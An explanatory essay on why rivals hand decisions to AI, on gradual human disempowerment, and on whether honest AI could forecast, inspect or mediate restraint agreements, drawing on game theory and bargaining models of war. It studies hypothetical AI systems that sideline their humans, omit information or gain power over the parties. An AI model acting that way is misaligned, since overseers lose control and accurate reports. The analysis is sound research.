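# Honest AI and agreements between rivals to limit delegation to AI

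## Competitive delegation and the tasks proposed for honest AI

Competitive delegation means handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) because rivals who do so would otherwise gain an advantage. A bank lets software approve loans, or an army lets software pick targets, although the people in charge would rather make the decision themselves if they could count on their competitors to do the same. When all the competitors feel this way, each could gain from a restraint agreement, in which rivals keep specified decisions under human control or limit the pace of AI development. Some writers on AI governance think that AI systems could help rivals reach such an agreement if the systems are honest. The systems would forecast the results of continued competition, mediate the negotiations and check each side's compliance. Other writers doubt that honest advice would be enough.

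### Two firms and two militaries

Suppose two rival investment firms, Alder and Birch, each own an AI system that selects investments. At present, a human manager must approve every investment. Approval takes half a day, and the best price may be gone by then. But it catches mistakes, such as a purchase based on a corrupted data feed, and it means that somebody at the firm understands what the firm owns. Each firm must decide whether to drop the requirement. The table below gives invented scores for the outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with Alder's score first.

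| | Birch keeps approval | Birch drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder drops approval | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch keeps approval, Alder does better by dropping it (4 rather than 3), because it reaches the good prices first. If Birch drops approval, Alder still does better by dropping it (2 rather than 1), because otherwise its clients leave. Birch reasons the same way, so both firms drop approval and score 2, when both would have scored 3 by keeping it. Neither gains a speed advantage, and both are exposed to mistakes that nobody checks for. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

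The argument for restraint depends on the bottom right-hand cell. If the AI systems chose so well that both firms would score 5 without human approval, dropping it would be an improvement, and an agreement to keep it would leave both worse off. An agreement with Birch would also matter little to Alder if Alder wanted to delegate only to save on salaries. Rivals have something to trade only in cases where delegation is competitive.

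In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) forecast that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they cannot compete.

Rival militaries face a similar problem to the firms when they decide whether an officer must approve each strike that an AI system recommends. The side that waits for its officer may fire second. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how commanders will conclude that the faster and possibly cheaper system should replace the human operator, and how refusing to adopt it may come to look irresponsible. As the systems take on more, operations grow too complex for anyone to oversee meaningfully, so a military that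 wanted to return decisions to its officers might find that they could no longer do the job.

The same paper makes the counterintuitive suggestion that the best arms control might be for each nation to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. The idea is less strange given the table, where Alder scores higher when Birch keeps approval, whatever Alder does (3 rather than 1, or 4 rather than 2). Militaries have a further reason to want this, since a human officer can doubt an alarm or refuse an order. According to the paper, such human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. Two states also have no authority above them that could impose human approval on both, as a regulator could for two firms.

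Some officials already describe the problem this way. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" between adopting responsible restrictions and not limiting themselves relative to adversaries. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's 20 principles. By late February, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 signatories, which did not include China or the United States. The low count is consistent with the minister's description but doesn't prove it, since a government may also refuse to sign because it dislikes the text or doesn't want any country to be restrained.

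### Gradual disempowerment

One firm that drops one approval step changes little, but Kulveit and colleagues expect many such steps together to produce gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. They argue that all three serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and all three need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to heed its citizens, much as some oil states do now. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

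Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice their share of decisions shrinking and coordinate to stop it. They answer that the pressures on each part of society affect the others. Citizens might use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and the policies they win will make them wealthier still. AI may also give states more influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to organise. The loss of influence is also hard to notice, because the economy might grow and people might live well while it happens. And a country that held back alone would risk a world in which the most powerful economies belong to the states whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard legal limits on AI's influence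 mostly as stopgaps whose success depends on international coordination.

All of this is a projection. Kulveit and colleagues supply mechanisms and historical parallels, and they list measures of human influence that researchers still need to develop. Much also depends on whether the loss of human influence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI might cause a civilisational catastrophe, accepts that individually reasonable decisions to delegate could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. But it counts disempowerment as permanent only if humans lose the practical ability to shape important objectives and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Temporary delegation does not meet that test, so Alder's choice does no lasting harm if Alder can reinstate its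 manager next year. Competition makes this doubtful, because a firm that reinstates approval alone gets the same lower payoff as a firm that never dropped it (1 rather than 2).

The loss may also begin before anyone removes a human from the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against autonomous AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their output departs from the values that humans working alone would have expressed, important work drifts away from human values even while humans are still involved. A rule that "a human must approve" would not prevent this, because Alder's manager could satisfy it by clicking "approve" on whatever the system recommends.

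Honest AI fits awkwardly into this argument. Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions are not enough, because the drift can occur even when every system behaves as intended. Yet they also list investing in tools for forecasting, cooperation and bargaining as a way to strengthen human influence.

### What honesty covers

Suppose Alder and Birch have agreed to keep human approval for every investment above $10 million, and that Birch may question Alder's AI system. Alder's new Singapore office has been investing larger sums without approval. Birch asks the system whether Alder has made any investments that large without human approval.

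If Alder never gave the system the Singapore records, the system may believe that the answer is no, and say so. It is then honest, since it asserts only what it believes, but its answer is not truthful because its belief is inaccurate. If it has the records and still answers no, its belief is accurate but its answer is a lie. If it has the records and declines to answer, it remains honest and truthful because it has asserted nothing false, but it lacks candour, the habit of volunteering relevant information. Candour matters even when the system does answer. If Birch had asked only about the London office, the system could have reassured Birch by replying, correctly, that London always obtained approval, but a candid system would also have mentioned Singapore.

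Much of this vocabulary comes from *Truthful AI* (2021), in which Owain Evans and colleagues proposed standards for AI systems that make statements to people. They were concerned about AI "lies", meaning falsehoods that some process actively selects for, as when training rewards a system for saying whatever sells a product. They distinguished an honest system, whose statements match its beliefs, from a truthful one, which avoids stating falsehoods. An outsider can often check a statement against the facts, but checking honesty requires some way of finding out what the system believes. Their standard lets a system stay silent, and follow-up questions only partly remedy omissions. A listener who suspects an omission can ask about it directly, but has to think of the question.

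Honesty also doesn't determine a system's goals. *Truthful AI* points out that a truthful system can still defect in a prisoner's dilemma, choosing the option that benefits itself at the other player's expense. Alder's system might tell Birch that it will stop seeking approval as soon as stopping becomes profitable, and then do so. It would have made no false statement, and Birch would at least have been warned.

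An honest system may also serve only its owner, just as a lawyer who may not lie in court still works for one client. Alder decides which records its system reads, who may question it and which subjects it must not discuss. When the system declines to answer, Birch cannot tell whether the silence conceals a breach or an ordinary trade secret. The two firms could settle this in advance by agreeing on a list of questions that the system must answer from a complete set of records. But Alder would have to grant that access, and the system's honesty could not substitute for it.

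### Forecaster, inspector and mediator

Proposals for using AI between rivals give it three tasks. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, covers all three. So does *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Both describe what such tools could do if someone built them well. Forethought requires that the parties trust the forecaster. This is a stronger requirement than honesty, because a rival would want evidence that the system is both honest and good at forecasting.

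A forecaster is meant to supply shared expectations. In the table above, both firms knew the scores, but real firms do not. Alder may expect to score 2 if both drop approval, while Birch expects to score 5 and so sees no reason to talk. Forethought suggests that trusted systems with strong track records could bring the parties' expectations into line. The effect would depend on the forecast. If it showed that unchecked mistakes would ruin even a firm that dropped approval alone, Alder would keep requiring its manager's approval out of self-interest and would need no agreement. If it confirmed the scores in the table, both firms would want an agreement, but each would still gain by breaking it.

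An inspector is meant to supply evidence without exposing secrets. Alder will not let Birch's staff read its trading records, and a military will be even less willing to show an adversary how its targeting works. An AI inspector could read the confidential records and report only the agreed findings, such as the number of investments above $10 million that no human approved. Forethought compares such systems to arms inspectors whom both sides could trust not to leak, and 80,000 Hours also hopes they would be impartial. Forethought's *design sketches for a more sensible world* describes such confidential monitoring systems as intermediaries for deals that would otherwise require a party to disclose highly sensitive information. Even an honest inspector would mistakenly report full compliance if it never received the Singapore records.

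A mediator's task is to propose terms. Alder tells it in confidence the highest threshold it would accept for investments that need no approval, Birch tells it the lowest, and the mediator looks for a figure that suits both without revealing either limit. Forethought observes that negotiations often miss the best available deal, especially when time is short, there are many parties, or they cannot share information openly. 80,000 Hours imagines a tool that simulates thousands of hours of negotiation and tests a vast number of possible agreements before proposing one. Confidentiality depends on security as well as honesty. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* says people could share sensitive information with an AI intermediary if the system were secure enough that they need not fear wider disclosure. Mediation is mainly meant to address what bargaining theorists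 call the private information problem, in which each side gains by misrepresenting what it knows. It helps less with the commitment problem, in which a party would later gain by breaking the deal.

A mediator can only propose terms. The *design sketches* also include AI arbitration, in which a system decides a dispute, but the losing party can ignore the ruling unless someone enforces it.

### Verification and enforcement

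Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitments. Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks them, or making it impossible to break them. For example, a speed camera can verify whether drivers keep to the speed limit, which can be enforced with fines or with a device in the engine that stops the car from exceeding it.

Suppose the inspector obtains the Singapore records, finds 14 investments that no human approved, and tells Birch. So far Alder has suffered no penalty. If both firms had deposited money with a bank and agreed to forfeit it after such a report, Alder would now lose its deposit. In the table, a firm gains one point by breaking the agreement (4 rather than 3), so a certain loss of more than one point would remove the temptation. Alternatively, the bank could prevent the breach, at least through its own accounts, by refusing every large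 transfer that lacked a manager's signature. States have fewer such options because there is no court or bank that both must obey. They can respond with sanctions or by abandoning their own restraint, but only if they know about the breach, so verification has value even though it imposes no penalty by itself.

Forethought separately mentions that sufficiently robust AI systems might enforce certain treaty provisions. Honesty bears directly on how well a forecaster, an inspector or a mediator works, because each produces statements. An enforcer would have to take actions such as seizing a deposit, blocking a transfer or shutting down a data centre. It needs power over the parties, and a guarantee that it never lies gives them little assurance about how it will use that power. Rivals who set up an AI enforcer to protect human control would be delegating one of the weightiest decisions in the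 arrangement. Forethought also warns that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort opponents through credible threats, or lock in humanity's choices before people are wise enough to make them.

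## The published case for honest AI as an aid to coordination, and the replies

An obvious objection to the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues is that people would ask their AI systems for advice, learn where the competition was leading and agree to stop. Researchers have argued about this mostly in online posts and comments, using small models and historical analogies but no experimental evidence.

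### The optimistic argument

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that he labels "very rough", Tom Davidson asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies could all lose power against their will. He assumes that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what the people they serve intend. He doubts that these leaders would lose power, and his reasons amount to the following argument. He leaves parts of the third and fourth premises implicit.

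1. Developers can build AI systems that are truthful and that serve their users' interests.
2. Leaders can obtain such systems and will want to consult them.
3. The systems forecast correctly that continued competition would cost the leaders their power.
4. The leaders believe the forecast and care enough about the loss to act.
5. Few parties have to agree, because a few states and companies lead in AI and governments can regulate the companies.
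6. The parties face the same choice repeatedly, which allows stable cooperation.
7. AI systems help the parties to coordinate.

Davidson concludes that the leaders could probably coordinate before they lost control, and that it might even be easy.

The sixth premise changes the problem that Alder and Birch faced. If Alder drops human approval this year, it gains one point (4 rather than 3). If Birch responds by dropping approval too, Alder loses one point in every later year (2 rather than 3), so a patient firm would keep its manager. Repetition doesn't guarantee this result, since two firms that have both dropped approval can also continue that way indefinitely.

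Davidson adds that people could study a gradual loss of influence while it happened, and respond with the help of AI. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gives no calculation, and he is much more worried if alignment remains unsolved.

### Greenblatt's case for self-interest

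The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related argument in comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under various ways of running a company or a government, and to reject any that the systems say would leave humans with no power. He finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask. But he adds that problems which require coordination to resolve "might not be like this". A company that hears bad news can change its own rules, but it can't change its rival's.

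Greenblatt later argued that coordination may be unnecessary because shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power and will vote against arrangements that would remove it. He also relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that if a strategy would let an AI system gain influence for itself, a person with an equally capable and loyal AI representative can use the same strategy. People who start with most of the world's wealth should therefore keep roughly that share, as long as they save rather than spend it. He concedes that the damage from everyone's pursuit of power could in principle leave every human with almost nothing, but he has not seen a plausible account of how this would happen.

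Greenblatt is defending human ownership, and he does not object to handing decisions to AI. He thinks what matters is who gets to spend the profits. By that standard, Alder could dismiss its manager, let software choose every investment and remain under human control, as long as its shareholders could still replace the software and collect the returns. If he is right, an agreement to keep human approval for each investment would protect human decision-making when it should protect human ownership.

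He also claims only that *some* humans would keep power, and says the typical person should not find this reassuring. Davidson likewise expects power to become much more concentrated.

Some of the paper's co-authors accept part of the objection. Duvenaud, a co-author, credits Greenblatt and others with the point that AI agents loyal to one person or organisation will eventually start working on the problem for them. A co-author who replied to Greenblatt in the comments said the main question was how difficult coordination would be. People might be fine if it is easy, but if it is hard they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

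### Whether leaders would ask, listen and act

Leaders already have access to good advice and often ignore it. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argues that an AI system that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not make them wise, which he calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". He says Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would all have told him that price controls would hurt Venezuela. Chávez either didn't ask or didn't listen, and Byrnes sees no reason why AI would have changed that. The example is weaker against Greenblatt than against Davidson's hope for an agreement, because Chávez remained president until his death despite the price controls, while Greenblatt's leaders would be hearing about a threat to their own position.

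Byrnes argues more convincingly that wise advice helps people make private decisions if they take it, but a treaty also needs the people who reject the advice. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to stop a race to reduce human oversight, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

A leader might also believe the forecast and carry on anyway. One of the paper's co-authors, replying to Davidson, imagined someone accepting a deal that gives them a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI takes over their domain. Each person who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same, because they need power in the short term to have any later.

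Kulveit doubts that leaders have as much control as Davidson and Greenblatt assume. He thinks a prime minister or chief executive gets status and money in exchange for serving the institution, and often serves it more than they direct it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the king, who once decided what to collect and how to spend it but now has almost no say. Kulveit expects institutions to align their AI systems with their own interests, leaving the people at the top to rubber-stamp decisions. Davidson asks why those people would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Charles I fought to keep his and was executed. The history therefore fits an open struggle over power at least as well as a gradual, unnoticed loss of it.

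Kulveit also described an AI adviser that is honest but of little use. When asked whether humans are losing their influence, it says that they are and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. It then explains that it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are supervising it. Its owner now knows about the problem but has to look elsewhere for a plan.

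Finally, leaders may not be able to buy a truthful adviser. In the best case he could make against his own view, Davidson imagined companies dropping truthful AI because it made them look bad, while customers and states preferred systems that flattered them. Eventually the companies' own staff might have no truthful system to consult. He doubts the market would go that far, because systems will have to be truthful wherever customers can check them, which might carry over to other subjects, and because employees would have strong reasons to want a truthful model for internal use.

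### The two-team model

David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks competition would leave little time for advice. He argues that if software can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to make a thoughtful decision is committing suicide. Greenblatt answered that he had never asked anyone to wait, and that people could let AI run the organisation and still ask it whether they were about to lose control.

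Krueger then proposed a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B, compete. Humans start in charge of both, and each team decides whether its humans should stay in charge for the next week. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The humans in A tell their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The humans in B give their AI the same instruction for B, but add that the humans must be sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A will survive and that its humans will no longer be in charge.

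His prediction follows if the AI systems are equally capable and start with equal resources. A's system can choose any plan that B's system can, as well as plans that remove the humans. Its best plan is therefore at least as good as B's, and better whenever removing the humans saves any time or money. Even a small advantage is enough, because a team that is 0.1% weaker at the end of the week loses everything. B's system could honestly warn its humans that their condition will lose them the contest, but this would not save B, because they would lose control if they dropped the condition.

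Greenblatt asked why both teams could not survive. If they can, the result depends on whether B's condition sets it back once or continually. In an invented example, both start with equal power, A's power grows by 10% a week, and the condition slows B's growth to 9%. B's share of their combined power falls from 50% to 38% after a year and to less than 1% after ten years. If the condition instead reduces B's power by 1% once, and both then grow at the same rate, B keeps 49.7% indefinitely. Greenblatt identifies whether the setback is one-time or continual as a central disagreement. He reads Krueger as expecting a perpetual "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system aligned as well as powerful, and he thinks that accepting a setback once would achieve something lasting.

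Greenblatt would also change B's instruction, so that its humans ask the AI to make them as powerful as possible in expectation without requiring that they stay in charge every week. If alignment is solved, B's system can compete exactly as A's does while deferring to its humans about how to use the resources in the long run. It would need to spend only a little on keeping them alive, and he puts the present cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output. Even if only one side could win, B would then have almost a 50% chance.

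This answer works if B's humans can trust a system that they may be unable to correct later. Krueger argues that it would be irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned system without strong evidence that it is aligned. He expects such evidence to be extremely costly, so teams that skip the checks would win. He also describes a system that candidly offers to build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, but which will let its owners win if it is. He expects people to accept. If they accept ten such offers in a row, and the risks are independent, the chance that every successor is aligned is about 35%.

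Greenblatt's own figures are less encouraging if alignment is unsolved. He assumes that B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that B pauses for a month to work on safety, with a 50% chance of success. B then finishes first only if it started more than a month ahead. That happens a third of the time, and the safety work succeeds in half of those cases, so B's chance of winning with its humans in control falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Greenblatt replies that this would be a failure of alignment, made worse because A's humans don't care about losing control, and that he would not call it gradual disempowerment.

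He adds that if A's humans did care, coordination would be possible in principle but might not work. An extension of his figures shows when they would need to coordinate. Suppose each team wants its own humans to win and stay in control, and a team that skips the pause still has a 40% chance of keeping control of its AI. The table gives each team's percentage chance of getting what it wants, with A's first.

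| | B pauses | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 25, 25 | 17, 27 |
| A rushes | 27, 17 | 20, 20 |

Each team does better by rushing, whether the other pauses (27 rather than 25) or rushes (20 rather than 17), so they face the same prisoner's dilemma as Alder and Birch. But if rushing gave only a 20% chance of keeping control, A would do worse by rushing, whether B paused (13 rather than 25) or rushed (10 rather than 17). Each team would then pause without any agreement, as Greenblatt's argument implies. An honest and accurate forecast would therefore be most useful to teams that overestimate their chances.

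A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests changing the contest by creating a secure system that gives more resources to those who opt in and cooperate. Several teams that kept humans in charge could then outperform one that didn't, if they gained more from cooperating than they lost through human control. They would still have to build the system and trust one another enough to join it.

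### How many parties, and what each could check

Davidson weakened several of his own premises when he argued the other side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular customers. An agreement might then need hundreds of company executives and government officials, and democratic checks and balances would slow it down. Some of these people would refuse a deal that benefited everyone because they thought the other side had done terrible things. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* added that even willing parties have to divide the gains from cooperation, and often no split is clearly correct.

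Davidson also saw a difficulty in using one AI system to check another. Suppose that two countries want to train a powerful system jointly, and the first country's AI must confirm that the second country's AI will keep to a commitment. It would have to inspect all the training data and code to make sure nothing was faked or hidden. The second country would refuse, because the inspecting system might pass secrets to the first. Someone would therefore have to verify each country's AI before it could inspect the other's. Even with a confidential inspector of the kind Forethought describes, both countries would have to trust whoever built it.

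Strong commitments might require more than inspection. In Davidson's scenario, the parties would have to hand full military power to AI to make their promises binding, and people remain wary of doing so. He found the pessimistic case more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks power will probably be more concentrated than in the scenario, which would make agreement easier.

### Forethought's case and its warning

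Forethought makes a broader case for AI that helps people coordinate. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* and its 2026 sketches of coordination technology, it suggests that better coordination may be nearly necessary for a safe transition to advanced AI. This is a reason to build the tools before anyone knows whether leaders would use them well, but it doesn't show that the tools would work.

Forethought also warns that the same tools could help cartels and people plotting coups. Alder and Birch could use a mediator to agree on higher fees for their clients and an inspector to confirm that neither was secretly undercutting the other. An officer plotting a coup risks arrest if he approaches a loyal colleague, but a confidential intermediary could tell each plotter how many others would join without naming them. Both groups would want the system to be honest with them, so a guarantee of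 honesty would make it more useful to them too.

The warning applies to the optimistic argument. A few leaders who used AI to preserve their own power, possibly harming everyone else, would satisfy most of Davidson's premises. Whether an agreement among them protected the public would depend on who took part and what they agreed to.

### Which premises concern honesty

Honesty is central to the premises that leaders can get truthful advice and that AI can help rivals coordinate, because in both cases people act on an AI system's statements. A leader seeking advice needs a system that is honest with its own user. Coordination also requires that a rival have grounds to believe the system, and Davidson's two countries could not provide those grounds. For the forecast to be correct, as another premise holds, the system needs skill and good information as well as honesty.

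The argument also requires leaders to care about a loss that may come long after they have enjoyed the benefits. It depends too on the number of parties, which is determined by how many companies and states can build competitive systems and whether governments can control their own companies. Repetition helps only if a breach leaves the other side strong enough to respond. In Krueger's model it does not, because the weaker team is eliminated after a week. If the real contest works this way, B's humans need some way to stop A from rushing, and an honest adviser cannot stop A for them.

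## Bargaining models of why rivals fail to agree

If a race would hurt both competitors, they could presumably predict its likely outcome, divide the gains accordingly and avoid the harm of racing. Political scientists ask why states go to war instead of making a similar deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that the usual answers, that no world government prevents wars or that each side expected to gain, don't explain why the two sides didn't settle beforehand. He concluded that rational leaders fail to reach a deal because they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, because they cannot commit to keeping the deal or, less plausibly, because they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

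### The range of possible deals

Fearon wrote about war, but his model also fits a race to delegate to AI, provided that both sides lose something by racing. Suppose two states, A and B, both want the income from a new industry, worth 100. They can race to hand decisions to AI as fast as possible, with the winner taking all the income, or they can keep humans in control and share the income. A has a 0.6 chance of winning the race. Racing costs each state 15, mostly through accidents that a human would have prevented.

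A expects to gain 45 from racing (60 minus 15), and B expects to gain 25 (40 minus 15). A will therefore accept any deal that gives it at least 45. B will accept any deal that leaves it at least 25, so A can get at most 75. Any share for A between 45 and 75 is better for both states than racing. The range is 30 wide because the two states together save 30 by not racing. Fearon showed that such a range always exists if the contest is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

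The two states may still fail to agree. If A believes that its chance of winning is 0.8, it demands at least 65. If B believes that A's chance is only 0.4, B expects to gain 45 from racing and offers A at most 55. They race, and each loses 15, because they disagree about the odds. This happens whenever the gap between their estimates, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the combined costs of racing. Here the gap is 0.4 and the prize is 100, which gives 40, while the combined costs are 30.

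An honest estimate of 0.6 that both states accepted would restore the original range. Even a mistaken estimate would allow a deal if both believed it. If both put A's chance at 0.7, any share for A between 55 and 85 would seem better than racing. But B might then concede 80 and keep only 20, when racing at the true odds would be worth 25, and it would want to abandon the deal once it learned this. The forecaster's accuracy therefore affects both whether the parties reach a deal and whether it lasts.

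Fearon's clearest historical case of such a disagreement is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chance of winning at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own largely untested army had improved.

Fearon attributes such disagreements to secrets, since perfectly rational analysts with the same information should reach the same estimate. He accepts that real analysts might also disagree because war is complicated. An AI forecaster could use public information to help with complicated questions, but it could help with secrets only if somebody gave it access to them.

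### Why rivals can't just tell each other

B could tell A how strong it is and how much it would mind a race. In Fearon's model, this has no effect if B loses nothing by making the announcement. Whatever its true position, B would say what makes A demand the least, so A ignores it. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

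Japan also had reason to stay quiet in 1904 because explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia stop it. An AI inspector might in principle have solved both problems by reading the Japanese plans and telling Russia only Japan's chance of winning. Russia would have needed a reason to trust the inspector, and Japan would have had to accept that even a figure of 50% might prompt Russia to send reinforcements.

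Rivals can also fail to agree when they share the same estimate of the odds. Suppose A and B both know that A's chance is 0.6, but A doesn't know whether racing would cost B 15 or 35. If the cost is 15, B expects to gain 25 from racing and will let A have up to 75. If the cost is 35, B expects to gain only 5 and will let A have up to 95. Suppose A can make one final demand. B will certainly accept a demand for 75, but will accept a demand for 95 only if its cost is 35. If A thinks there is a 70% chance of that, demanding 95 is worth 80 to A on average (a 70% chance of 95 and a 30% chance of the 45 it expects from racing). A therefore demands 95, and there is a 30% chance of a race that both could have avoided.

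A truthful report of B's cost would prevent that race, but B might not permit the report. If A thought the two costs equally likely, it would demand only 75, because the gamble of demanding more would be worth 70. B would then keep 25 if its cost were high, but only 5 if it disclosed that cost. It would therefore prefer that its AI decline to answer, which an AI can do without being dishonest. A might take the refusal as a sign that B's cost was high, but only if it expected B to answer when its cost was low.

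States try to solve the problem by sending signals that a bluffing state would be reluctant to send. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops and making public promises that a leader would be embarrassed to break. These signals can be dangerous, because a mobilisation that proves a state's resolve also makes war more likely. A trustworthy AI report could replace them, and this is probably the strongest case for honest AI in Fearon's framework. But if the rival cannot check that the AI is honest, it has no more reason to believe the AI's report than the state's own announcements.

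Removing private information would not necessarily have prevented any particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many rivals with private information still reach a settlement, and the paper treats a given pair's failure to do so as a matter of chance.

Some prizes are hard to divide, since only one state can be the first to build a particular system. Fearon doubts that this often explains war, because the winner can compensate the loser, or the two can draw lots, as some mafia families did to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a lottery is always better than fighting if both sides honour the result. If A and B drew lots with a 60% chance for A, A would expect 60 and B would expect 40, each 15 more than it would expect from racing. But if B loses the draw, it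 gets nothing by honouring the result and can expect 25 by racing anyway. Powell therefore regards indivisible stakes as a commitment problem.

### When power is about to shift

Suppose that A and B agree about the odds and the costs, and both know that A's new AI systems will raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.95 next year. A will then expect to gain 80 from racing (95 minus 15), so it will refuse any smaller share, and B can get at most 20 from a deal. B expects 25 from racing now, so it races, although both states would prefer a permanent deal that gave A 60. A would promise today to accept 60 next year, but both know that it will want 80 then.

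B is certain to race if the shift in power is worth more than the combined costs of racing. Here the shift is worth 35 and the costs are 30. If A's chance rose only to 0.8, the shift would be worth 20, B's best later deal would be 35, and B might wait. In Powell's more general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side receives what it could get by fighting.

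A truthful report of the coming shift gives B a reason to race. If B had not known about A's new systems, it would have accepted a deal for this year and waited. Fearon says this kind of war happens despite the two sides' agreement about their relative power, and partly because of it. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. An accurate forecast could prevent the race only if B had overestimated the shift.

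A could try paying B in advance. If A paid 6 today and could not take it back, B could end up with 26 by waiting, which is better than racing. The condition therefore assumes that A has too little to pay up front. In Powell's model, A can offer only what is available now, which may be small compared with what the two will divide in the future. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the leader in a technology race keeps paying the laggard by sharing other discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. When the rewards of leading are high, this works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

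Powell argues that secrets cannot explain many long or deliberate wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other well. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Hitler partly because it was unsure what he wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it learned more. Days before the war, the British foreign secretary wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell thinks that Germany's remaining uncertainty about whether Britain would fight might explain why war broke out in 1939, but that it less easily explains Germany's all-out air offensive in the summer of 1940.

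A similar problem arises when the state that moves first has an advantage. If delegating first raises a state's chance of winning by 0.2, A can expect 65 from moving first (80 minus 15) and B can expect 45 (60 minus 15). They would need a total of 110 to be willing to wait, but there is only 100 to share. Even if each can predict the other's behaviour perfectly, neither can trust the other to wait. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

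The terms of a deal can also shift power. If A demands that B surrender its AI chips, B will be weaker in every later negotiation, just as a state that gives up a strategic mountain range is easier to attack. In the models that Powell reviews, a large shift in the balance of power can cause a war, but a series of concessions need not if each changes the balance only slightly. This suggests that rivals might find it easier to give up chips in small batches than to close one decisive data centre.

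Finally, an agreement may cost too much to maintain. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely and wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best moment instead. In the example above, not racing saves A and B 30 in total. If watching each other cost more than that, they would be better off racing. Cheaper inspection by AI could therefore make some agreements worthwhile, even if it found only what human inspectors could have found.

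### What accurate information changes in three games

Whether rivals agree depends largely on how they rank the possible outcomes. Alder and Birch, the two investment firms from earlier, must each decide whether to keep human approval. The table shows Alder's scores for the outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), in three games.

| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
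| Both keep approval | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only Alder drops it | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both drop it | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only Birch drops it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, Alder wants to keep approval if Birch does. With these scores, it will keep approval if it thinks Birch is more than 50% likely to do the same. If Birch has the same preferences, an honest and well-informed inspector could be all they need. Fearon thought two states in this position should find it easy to solve the problem by talking.

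In the prisoner's dilemma, the same report doesn't change Alder's choice, because Alder does better by dropping approval whatever Birch does. Accurate information is useful only if something else depends on it, such as a penalty or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

In deadlock, Alder prefers both sides dropping approval (a payoff of 3) to both keeping it (a payoff of 2), so it would refuse even an agreement that a court could enforce perfectly. An honest adviser would confirm that Alder is right to refuse, and Birch would at least learn that seeking an agreement was a waste of time.

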